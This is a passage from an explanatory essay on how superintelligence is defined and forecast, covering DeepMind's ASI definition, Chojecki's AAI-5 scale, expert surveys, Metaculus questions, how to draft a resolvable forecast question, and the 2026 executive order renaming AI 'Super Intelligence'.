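It is less clear how many tasks the system has to win. *Defining AI Agents* describes the levels as minimum thresholds across tasks, whereas Genewein and colleagues paraphrase the competent level as median human performance on "most" cognitive tasks. The difference changes how the grid classifies the previous section's imaginary machine, which was ahead of the best human in 92 fields out of 100 and behind in five. If "most" is enough, the machine is a superintelligence on this grid, although it met almost none of the verbal definitions. If the threshold applies to every field, the machine's level depends on its worst field and could be anywhere from emerging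 to virtuoso.

Critics have also objected to having only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued in 2025 that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a "broad" column between the other two. More columns describe a partly general system better, but they don't settle how many tasks a superintelligence needs to master.

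### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and has revised it since. Legg and Hutter are among its authors, but the paper doesn't use their formula literally. It borrows the picture of a continuous scale with AIXI at the top and describes two regions lower down in words. AGI is a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI is far above that, and Genewein and colleagues describe the requirements as follows:

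- The system must be superhuman in virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Systems that excel in a single domain, such as AlphaFold, don't count.
- It must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people.
- Each group spends ten years on a single problem.
- The group has the technology, textbooks and other products of culture that were available in 2010.
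- The system must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which means within about a year.

If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000 people, the group would do 200,000 to 900,000 person-years of work in ten years. At 40 years per career, that equals 5,000 to 22,500 whole careers spent on one problem. The system would have about a year to produce something better than all of that work combined. Good's definition, by comparison, required a machine to far surpass any one person.

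Person-years convey the scale but aren't interchangeable. A million people working for ten weeks also supply about 200,000 person-years, but they would probably achieve much less, because many research steps depend on earlier ones. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, but one better organised than any that exists. Their standard is the best result that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether it came from a team of ideal size or from one outstanding individual. A single ASI could also consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so the definition doesn't require deciding whether the copies form one intellect.

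The tenfold speed requirement is hard to reconcile with "virtually all tasks". Genewein and colleagues list real time among the limits that apply even to an ASI, because some experiments on living things or whole societies can't be simulated precisely enough and must be run in full. An ASI can't find out by experiment in one year how a treatment affects patients after eight years. The definition works only if such tasks are few or if the speed-up applies to the thinking alone.

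The paper's summary gives a shorter version with a smaller group, "thousands" of experts who work for "years". That could mean 3,000 people working for three years, which is 9,000 person-years and less than a twentieth of the smallest figure above. The summary also leaves out the technology date. Anyone who quotes "DeepMind's definition" from the summary is quoting a standard that is much easier to meet.

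#### Why 2010?

People become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard for "better than humans" keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues argue that if the human group could use any technology it was able to invent, it could first build an ASI and then let the ASI solve the problem. No machine could then clearly outperform people, and the definition would be useless. They judge that ten years of work from a 2010 starting point would not be enough to build an ASI. Chalmers fixed the human baseline at current standards for a similar reason.

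Because the date is fixed, the people in the comparison have no modern AI, while real experts do, and this difference grows every year. A system could beat the 2010 group, and so count as an ASI under this definition, but still lose to a group of experts working today with the best AI available.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that would exclude such a system. Under a "human obsolescence" definition, an AI is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. This definition wouldn't need a technology date, because it depends only on whether people improve the AI's performance.

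They set it aside for two reasons. First, it raises the bar, perhaps by a lot, if people can still add something useful well above the level at which the first definition calls a system ASI. Second, calling people "obsolete" would be misleading, because even if they could add no thinking of their own, someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile.

#### How would anyone check?

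Nobody can run this comparison, because each field would require tens of thousands of experts, ten years and a convincing reconstruction of 2010. Genewein and colleagues agree that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks", and they say that designing a finite test for general superhuman ability is an unsolved problem. They add that we might not recognise an ASI if we gave it only mundane tasks.

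A judge would have to rely on estimates. Some single achievements would be persuasive. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested asking whether an AI could arrive at general relativity with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. This test is easier to imagine running, although the training data would have to exclude everything later. Passing it would show only that the system was brilliant at physics. Genewein and colleagues list other ideas, including contests between AIs, tests that AIs set for one another, and indirect signs such as economic productivity. A contest can show which of two systems is stronger even when both are far better than people, as with chess engines, but it doesn't show how either compares with a group of experts.

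### AAI-5, a definition with a pass mark

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tried to write a definition that people could apply. The Kardashev scale, which the title refers to, ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use, coordination and economic output. They would then combine the scores into one index using a geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the tenth root of the product of the scores, though the proposed weights are slightly unequal. The method penalizes uneven scores. With equal weights, a system with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. A zero on any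 axis makes the index zero.

AAI-5 adds a comparison with groups of experts. Tasks fall into families, and the AI and the experts attempt the same tasks under the same constraints. In each family, evaluators divide the AI's average lead by its standard error, an estimate of how much the lead could vary by chance. Chojecki suggests a pass mark of 2, roughly the usual standard for statistical significance.

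In an example with invented numbers, the AI averages 0.84 in a family of tasks and the experts average 0.80, a lead of 0.04. The lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.2 ÷ √25 = 0.04, so the margin is 1 and the AI fails. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.02, so the margin is 2 and the AI passes. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.004 would be enough to pass.

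The statistical margin measures how sure we are that the AI is ahead, so even a trivial lead can count as "superhuman" if the test is long enough. Verbal definitions that say "greatly" or "far" refer to the size of the lead. To cover both, an evaluator could also require a minimum lead, such as 0.1.

One part of Chojecki's condition requires a significant lead in at least 95% of task families, and the other requires a significant lead in all of them. He acknowledges that the second part makes the first redundant and says he keeps the 95% as a reminder. The machine with 92 leads fails both parts, but one with 96 would be a superintelligence under the first part and not the second.

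The remaining conditions require more than being better than people. In at least 80% of the families, improvement per unit of resources must not be slowing down, and in the rest it may slow only slightly. The system must also keep finding new tools and score at least 0.9 for economic output. None of the verbal definitions requires a superintelligence to keep improving, but under these conditions a system that beat every group of experts in the world at everything would fail if its developer froze it.

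AAI-5 is testable largely because its standard is lower than Google DeepMind's. Chojecki doesn't say how many experts a group needs or how long they should work, so five specialists working for an afternoon might be enough. He also allows a comparison with the best existing software instead of experts. In chess, that would mean beating the strongest chess engine, which is far harder than beating any human team. Evaluators would have to settle these details themselves, because the paper is purely theoretical and Chojecki released no tasks and tested no real systems.

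He also proves that a system at AAI-3, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 after using a finite amount of resources. The proof assumes that every axis rises at no less than some fixed rate until it reaches its threshold, and that the leads over the experts grow in the same way, so all of them eventually reach the required levels. Chalmers's case of diminishing returns breaks these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show whether real systems would stall.

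### Is there one quantity to measure?

All these schemes rank systems, but many critics doubt that intelligence can be ranked. Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions has a long history in psychology, which Legg and Hutter review. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, memory and reasoning. Howard Gardner argued that the components of intelligence are separate enough to be different intelligences, such as musical and spatial intelligence. J. P. Guilford's theory had 120 categories, which other psychologists criticised as too fine to measure.

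Defenders of intelligence as a single quantity point to Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it, so someone can have high general ability and an especially good ear for music.

This evidence doesn't carry over to machines, because the correlation holds among people, whose brains have much in common, and nothing guarantees it for software. Legg and Hutter themselves point out that IQ testing relies on the assumption that the person taking the test isn't just a collection of special-purpose routines for IQ questions. A computer program could be just that, and could score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else.

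Their own measure doesn't need *g*. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, added up over environments, so those abilities can be as separate as Gardner thought. This is a good answer to the claim that a single score is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that it is uninformative. In the toy case, an agent with expected rewards of 0.7 and 1.0 would score about 0.119, exactly the same as agent A with 0.9 and 0.2, even though it does well in both environments and agent A does badly in one. Genewein and colleagues accept that agents with similar scores below the maximum can have very different abilities.

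The choice of formula can matter as much as the abilities themselves. The lopsided system with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 gets 0.82 with an ordinary average and 0.72 with Chojecki's geometric mean. His optional penalty for unevenness multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median, which reduces the system's result to 0.24. Nothing about the system determines which of the three numbers is its real level of ability.

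*Artificial superintelligence* in the "Levels of AGI" sense, the Google DeepMind definition and the main condition for AAI-5 are easier to defend against this objection, because none of them requires a total score. If a machine beats the best humans in every field, it comes out ahead however anyone weights the fields. The weights matter only when each side is better in some fields. The objection is therefore strong against a ranking of two uneven AI systems, but much weaker against the claim that a machine ahead in everything is more capable than people. It is somewhat stronger when a definition uses "virtually all" or "95%", since the remaining few per cent might be the fields that somebody cares about most.

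Even if a machine wins in every field on a list, the result covers only those fields. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines claims about AGI, argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim chooses the set and can widen or narrow it after seeing the results. The best reply, which the paper also gives, is practical. If a system produces expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding further proof of generality starts to look like metaphysics.

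That reply is convincing about usefulness, because an employer can see that work is good without a theory of intelligence. But superintelligence is a claim about nearly all fields, including ones where nobody is paid and no test exists, so it still depends on which fields are chosen. The simplest protection is for someone other than the developer to publish the list of tasks, the human comparison group and the pass mark before the system attempts the tasks.

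## Writing a forecast question about superintelligence

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich listed nine predictions for the coming year in his annual *State of AI Report*, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it is the only one without a definition, so nobody will know how to score it. Benaich is stricter about scoring than most forecasters. He graded his ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong. He holds that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" states no conditions to check.

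To turn a statement about superintelligence into a forecast question that can be settled, the question writer has to choose the event, the evidence that would show it has happened, the judge of that evidence, the deadline, and a rule for unclear cases. People who run forecasting contests need all of this to score the forecasts, while people who run surveys can skip most of it because they only collect opinions.

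### Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2024

Many of the numbers people quote about superintelligence come from surveys that asked about something else first. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They then told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and asked how likely it was that within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI's arrival there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

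That wording is easier to satisfy than "virtually all domains of interest" in Bostrom's book. The imaginary machine from earlier, far ahead in 80 of 100 fields, would satisfy the easier wording if each field were a profession.

One good reason to ask in two steps is that researchers know roughly what jobs people do and how well they do them, so they can picture a machine doing the same, whereas nobody has seen work far beyond the best human's. The two steps also separate disagreement about when machines will catch up with people from disagreement about how quickly they will then far surpass them. Müller and Bostrom also expected a few simple questions to get more replies. Even so, one expert replied that they couldn't tell what a "typical human" was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what "most" professions meant.

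The drawback is that no respondent gave a date for superintelligence. These are the median answers from the four groups:

| Group | Replies | HLMI, 50% chance by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
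| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% is high largely because the people at the AGI conferences were the largest group and by far the most confident. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes the same criticism of the HLMI dates, since researchers who have chosen to work on general intelligence may be inclined to expect it early. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI.

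AI Impacts has used the same two steps since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its first survey, with 352 respondents. Across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median probability given to superintelligence two years after HLMI stayed at 10%, and the median for thirty years after rose only from 50% to 60%. To keep the questionnaire short, Grace and colleagues put many questions to random subsets of respondents, so only about 280 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey answered the superintelligence question.

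The surveys also show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. The clearest example is from 2023, when the forecast date was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which the survey calls "full automation of labor". The gap was similar in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues list some possible reasons. People who answered about HLMI had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, while those who answered about occupations did not. Only the occupations group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and thinking through real jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have answered about when employers would use the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

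The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, giving the two groups equal weight. The published date of 2047 comes from that average, so it isn't the date that a middle respondent gave.

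Other surveys from this period used similar names for different thresholds. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI could do the tasks that humans are paid for. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of those tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50, so the higher threshold doubled the forecast time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the forecast was a 50% chance that, by 2060, machines could do "every or almost every task" that people can do. Both this definition and the one AI Impacts uses are called HLMI, but only the AI Impacts definition includes cost.

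The oldest such poll is from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. According to *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015), 63 people answered, and their median was fifty years, or 2022. Almost every later survey has found a shorter wait. Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages, with 25% for "more than fifty years", but the column adds up to only 62. The figures fit Grace's account much better as numbers of people, which would mean that about 40% chose "more than fifty years".

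### Questions that somebody has to settle

Metaculus is an online platform where anybody can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. One of its older questions, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for the date when a single unified system can pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which
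- a score of at least 90% on the Winograd schema challenge, a set of short language puzzles that most people find easy
- a score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The evidence can be a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers". If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The date that counts is the day the system's abilities become public, which could be long after its developers first had it running. So the author made nearly all the choices a question needs, and most are easy to apply.

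The question's weak point is that passing all four tests may not amount to general intelligence. Metaculus now calls a system that passes them the first "weakly general AI system", a more modest name than the original "Artificial General Intelligence". In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that the academic Ethan Mollick considered three of the four tests met, with only the Atari game remaining. Mollick credited the three to different models (GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5), whereas the question requires one system to pass all four, though a newer model may well manage those three. By the middle of 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027, but its accuracy may depend on whether anyone tests a leading model on the Atari game.

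A second question has harder tests. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of the question from February 2026. Among other things, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and follow instructions to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. The median forecast in that copy was April 2033. A few months later, the median was 8 November 2030, with the same criteria.

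*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, by a user called casens (2021), asks how long after weak AGI superintelligence will arrive. The question counts an AI as superintelligent if it can do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field, either by itself or by designing other systems to do it. Unlike the usual definitions, this one only requires the AI to equal the best humans, not to beat them by a margin. But it also covers physical tasks such as professional football, which most definitions leave out. The median forecast was 32.6 months in late 2025 and 28.1 months by mid-2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from about 8 months to nearly 10 years.

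### The newest panels and where forecasts stand

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the standing panel whose experts put AGI at 2050, if it comes before 2100 at all. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments about world events. Panel members answer new questions every month or so. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

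For the AGI question, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made a majority of the panel the judge, using this definition:

- The system is on sale.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, going by how people performed in 2025.
- It can do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

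This careful wording fixes the human baseline, gives numbers for both breadth and skill, and includes the price. The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts', with the same 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a median year of 2047 if it happens. But a footnote to the same post describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is much higher than the 90th percentile and close to superintelligence, except that it doesn't require a margin over humans. The definition in the main text is the one to quote with the 2050 date.

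Using a vote to settle a forecast question creates another risk, which is that the expected share of votes may be mistaken for the probability of winning. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best match at the end of that year. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Two posts, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explain the difference. A forecaster who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning. The institute has since corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to vote that way.

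The panel's short-range forecasts also bear on how far to trust its long-range ones. In an earlier round, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but this was four or five years' expected progress in a few months. In the spring 2026 round, experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. People who underestimate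 progress over the next few months may also underestimate it over the next few decades, although they won't necessarily.

The forecasts of late 2026 are far apart:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same for every occupation | 2098 |
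| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | One system passes the four easier tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | One system passes the harder tests | November 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises another open survey, in which the median forecast for HLMI was 2030. HLMI here meant AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task. The participants had been about right on AI benchmarks in 2025 but had underestimated AI companies' revenue.

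Part of this spread comes from the different thresholds that share the name AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight in their review for RAND. One requires a machine to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and another requires it to automate nearly all of AI research. A third compares the machine with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking, such as memory and reasoning, and GPT-5 scored 57% on it. A system could pass one of these thresholds years before another. Sarma and colleagues also warn that definitions don't explain all of the spread, since people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

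The way people write questions also makes the dates differ. A forecasting platform needs criteria that somebody can check, and these are usually narrower than the idea behind them and so easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes dates on forecasting platforms earlier than dates from surveys, which fits the table.

### Why two medians don't add up

None of the dates in the table is for superintelligence. Adding the median gap between AGI and superintelligence to a median date for AGI generally does not give the median date for superintelligence.

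Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2046. The same forecaster thinks that superintelligence will follow after 1, 3 or 15 years, also equally likely, whenever AGI arrives. The median date for AGI is 2031 and the median gap is 3 years, which add up to 2034. Here are the nine possible dates for superintelligence, each with the same probability:

| AGI arrives in | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 3 years | Gap of 15 years |
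|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2043 |
| 2031 | 2032 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 2046 | 2047 | 2049 | 2061 |

Only four of the nine dates are in 2034 or earlier, so the chance of superintelligence by 2034 is 44%. The true median is the fifth date in order, 2043, which is nine years later than the sum.

Adding the median forecast for AGI's arrival to the median forecast for the gap between AGI and superintelligence gives a date that is too early, because both forecasts are skewed towards long delays. Neither the wait for AGI nor the gap can be less than zero, but either could be very long, and one long delay is enough to make superintelligence late. The medians would add correctly if both forecasts were symmetrical around their medians and independent of each other.

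They would also add correctly if an early AGI always came with a short gap and a late one with a long gap. The only possible dates would then be 2029, 2034 and 2061, with a median of 2034. If an early AGI came with the longest gap instead, perhaps because the first AGI would have too few chips to do much research, the dates would be 2034, 2043 and 2047, and the median would be 2043 again. So we need to know how the two forecasts are connected as well as the forecasts themselves, and the published surveys don't report the connection.

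The same mistake is easy to make with Müller and Bostrom's figures, which are a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. A careless writer could report these as a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070. If the gap between HLMI and superintelligence doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, the two figures imply a chance of at least 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. The full probability is higher because HLMI could arrive after 2040 and superintelligence could still follow by 2070, but the two figures don't show how much higher.

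Adding the Metaculus medians leads to a contradiction. Adding the median gap of 28.1 months to 3 September 2027 gives early January 2030 for a machine that can match the best humans at every task. The median for the harder AGI question, which is about a machine that can hold a conversation and assemble a model car, is ten months later, in November 2030. But a machine that matches the best humans at every task can also do those things, so it can't arrive first. Some of the inconsistency may be due to different people answering, since about 1,900 forecasters answered the harder AGI question and only 357 answered the one about the gap.

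### How questions go wrong

Some criteria are so easy that a system nobody would call superintelligent could meet them. The tasks in the AGI tests presumably seemed to need general ability when they were chosen, but later systems managed several of them without it. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, gave a 76% chance that whatever settles the harder question will be something the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. Few people had traded on it and its creator is the only judge, so the 76% is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. A superintelligence question made up of ten famous exams and prizes would have the same problem.

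Other criteria are impossible to observe. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. That is sensible in a survey, but nobody can settle a bet on what a laboratory could have done. Similarly, no number of successes can show that a machine would succeed at "every task", though one failure can show that it would not. The Google DeepMind definition has the same problem.

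A subtler problem is that the judge may not be around after the event. casens scheduled the question about the gap to resolve in 2200, and it is hard to say who will run the website then. The panel that has to vote on AGI could have until 2099 to do so, and nobody can predict who its members will be. The problem is worse for people who think superintelligence could be disastrous. Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the forecast is 1%. If they are, nobody will be left to award or receive points. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore always answer close to zero, which makes the 1% nearly worthless as evidence of what people believe.

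Having forecasters bet money doesn't solve this problem. Sarma and colleagues note that a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's money until the bet is settled, and that traders with a stake in AI companies might want to move the price for reasons unrelated to their forecasts.

One way to avoid defining superintelligence is to let people vote on whether it exists. Manifold ran a monthly poll that asked its users whether weak AGI existed but left the term undefined, with plans for a matching poll about superintelligence. At one point a third of the respondents thought weak AGI existed. Such a poll always produces an answer and doesn't rely on one person's criteria. But if the result changes, we can't tell whether the machines improved, different people voted, or people began to use the word differently.

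### One question in three drafts

A first attempt might be:

> Will superintelligence exist by 2035?

A question such as "Will superintelligence exist by 2035?" leaves out almost all the details needed to settle it. "By 2035" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Two people who agree about every fact could still give different answers if one uses Good's definition and the other uses Bostrom's. A developer could claim success and a critic could deny it, and the question's wording would allow both answers.

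The second draft settles the event and the deadline:

> Will an AI system be better than the best human experts in at least 95 of 100 listed fields by 31 December 2035?

This is an improvement, provided the author publishes the list now. But "better" has no minimum margin, so even a tiny lead would count. The draft also doesn't specify whether the experts can use AI, who compares them with the system, or what happens if the most capable system is secret. If a company announced on 30 December 2035 that its system had passed the company's private tests, people would disagree about how to resolve the question.

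The third draft makes the event a test result:

> Will the named testing body report, by 31 December 2035, that one AI system beat expert teams in at least 19 of 20 fields chosen at random from the list of 100 published on 1 January 2027?

It needs some rules underneath:

- In each field, the system and a team of three leading specialists do the same 20 tasks. The specialists have ten working days for each task and may use any software released before 2027. The system has one day and no human help.
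- Other specialists compare the results without knowing which is which. The system wins the field if they prefer its work on at least 18 of the 20 tasks. A tie on a task counts against the system.
- The testing body publishes the tasks and both sets of work afterwards. A developer's own announcement doesn't count.
- If the testing body no longer exists, a second named organisation takes over, and then a third.
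- If no full test has taken place by the deadline, the question is void and nobody gains or loses points.

The difference in time provides the margin, because a system that still wins when the humans get ten times as long is well ahead of them, at least when speed counts. Requiring 18 wins out of 20 protects against luck, since a system that judges were equally likely to prefer or reject would reach 18 or more about once in 5,000 attempts. Freezing the specialists' software at the end of 2026 serves the same purpose as the 2010 date in the Google DeepMind definition, but it is easier to arrange because the organisers can save copies of some of the programs now.

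Drawing 20 fields by lot keeps the cost manageable. The humans would need 12,000 working days, or about 50 person-years at 240 days a year, which is expensive but possible. Sampling introduces some error. A system that would win in 95 of the 100 fields would pass about 74% of the time, because the draw might include two or more of its five weak fields. The imaginary machine with a wide lead in only 80 fields would pass about 5% of the time.

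Because the question is void if no full test takes place, a forecast of 30% means a 30% chance that a system passes if there is a full test. To find the chance that a system will pass by the deadline, forecasters also need to estimate whether a full test will take place. If the chance of that is 60%, the chance of a pass by the deadline is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

The third draft still has a narrower target than superintelligence. It covers only work that specialists can compare on paper or on a screen, so it excludes skills such as calming a frightened patient or running a country. It also leaves out any system that its developer keeps secret. Nor does it help a forecaster who thinks that nobody will be left to read the report. That forecaster would do better to bet on an earlier and safer milestone, such as a system that wins in 10 of the 20 fields, because people would still be alive to collect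 and spend the winnings.

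## Telling a label, a goal and a claim apart

Many sentences that contain the word "superintelligence" contain no prediction, so nobody can score them for accuracy. A company can put the word in its name, a government can use it for all of AI, and campaigners can demand a ban on it, without claiming that a machine has reached a particular level of ability. These uses are organising frames, which name a subject, a goal or a scenario. A threshold claim is a statement that a particular system has met a stated level of ability, or will meet it by some date.

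Four sentences from an imaginary company show the difference:

| Sentence | What it is | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Our Super Intelligence division made a profit." | A label | Accounts that show a loss |
| "We are building superintelligence." | A goal | Evidence that the company isn't trying |
| "We will have superintelligence by the end of 2030." | A claim about the future | No such system by then, if the company has explained what would count |
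| "Our new model is a superintelligence." | A claim about the present | A test that the model fails, on the same condition |

The company could be telling the truth in the first two sentences even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

### How to test a sentence

A quick test for a label is to replace "superintelligence" with "AI" and check whether the sentence loses any information about what the machine can do. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia once made this swap by accident. According to The National's *Typos and anger* (2026), he told a crowd in Washington that he wanted to advance AI, then apologised and said he meant "SI". He was talking about the same technology both times.

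Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Replacing "superintelligence" with "AI" does change his demand, because a ban on AI would cover software that filters spam or recommends films.

The test can miss a level of capability that the speaker describes in other words. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Replacing "superintelligence" with "AI" doesn't change the meaning, because the rest of the sentence already describes a very high level.

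The test also does not account for tone. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* points out that the word can suggest to users that a chatbot knows better than they do. They might then check its answers less carefully, even though the word gives no facts about the product.

If the word does carry information, four questions help to tell a goal from a claim, and a good claim from a poor one:

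- Which system? A claim needs a named model, or at least a description of one. "AI" in general has no single level of ability.
- Which level? The speaker should say whom the machine beats, in how many fields and by how much.
- Which date? "Soon" and "within reach" can hardly turn out to be wrong.
- What evidence? For a claim about the present, somebody should have measured something, preferably somebody outside the company. For a claim about the future, the speaker should explain what they would measure.

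If a company says "Our model is superintelligent" without naming a level or testing anything, the statement is still a claim rather than a goal, but nobody can check it. Wang names no system or date in his sentence and gives no unit for "1000x smarter". The sentence describes a scenario, so it is a frame. His separate warning that superintelligence is coming soon is a vague forecast.

### The executive order of 29 September 2026

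US government websites now contain many uses of "super intelligence" that don't indicate how capable a system is. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

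The order's purpose section compares what people can do with and without AI, although it sounds like a threshold claim. The full text, which the Hindustan Times reprinted, states that today's systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence" and enable Americans to do things that were previously impossible in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain". That last phrase resembles Bostrom's "practically every field", but Bostrom compared a machine with the best human brains. A tool can make new things possible without being more intelligent than its users, as a telescope does for astronomers.

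The purpose section makes one claim about ability, that the technology far exceeds what people envisioned when "artificial intelligence" came into use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, traces the name to John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, so it is doubtful that today's systems far exceed what McCarthy envisioned. Even if they do, that would not show that they exceed human ability.

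The order defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That statute covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It sets no minimum ability, so a spam filter, which predicts whether a message is junk, probably qualifies as AI under the statute and therefore as a Super Intelligence under the order.

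The order therefore doesn't claim that any system has reached a level. It doesn't identify a particular system, set a threshold or cite measurements.

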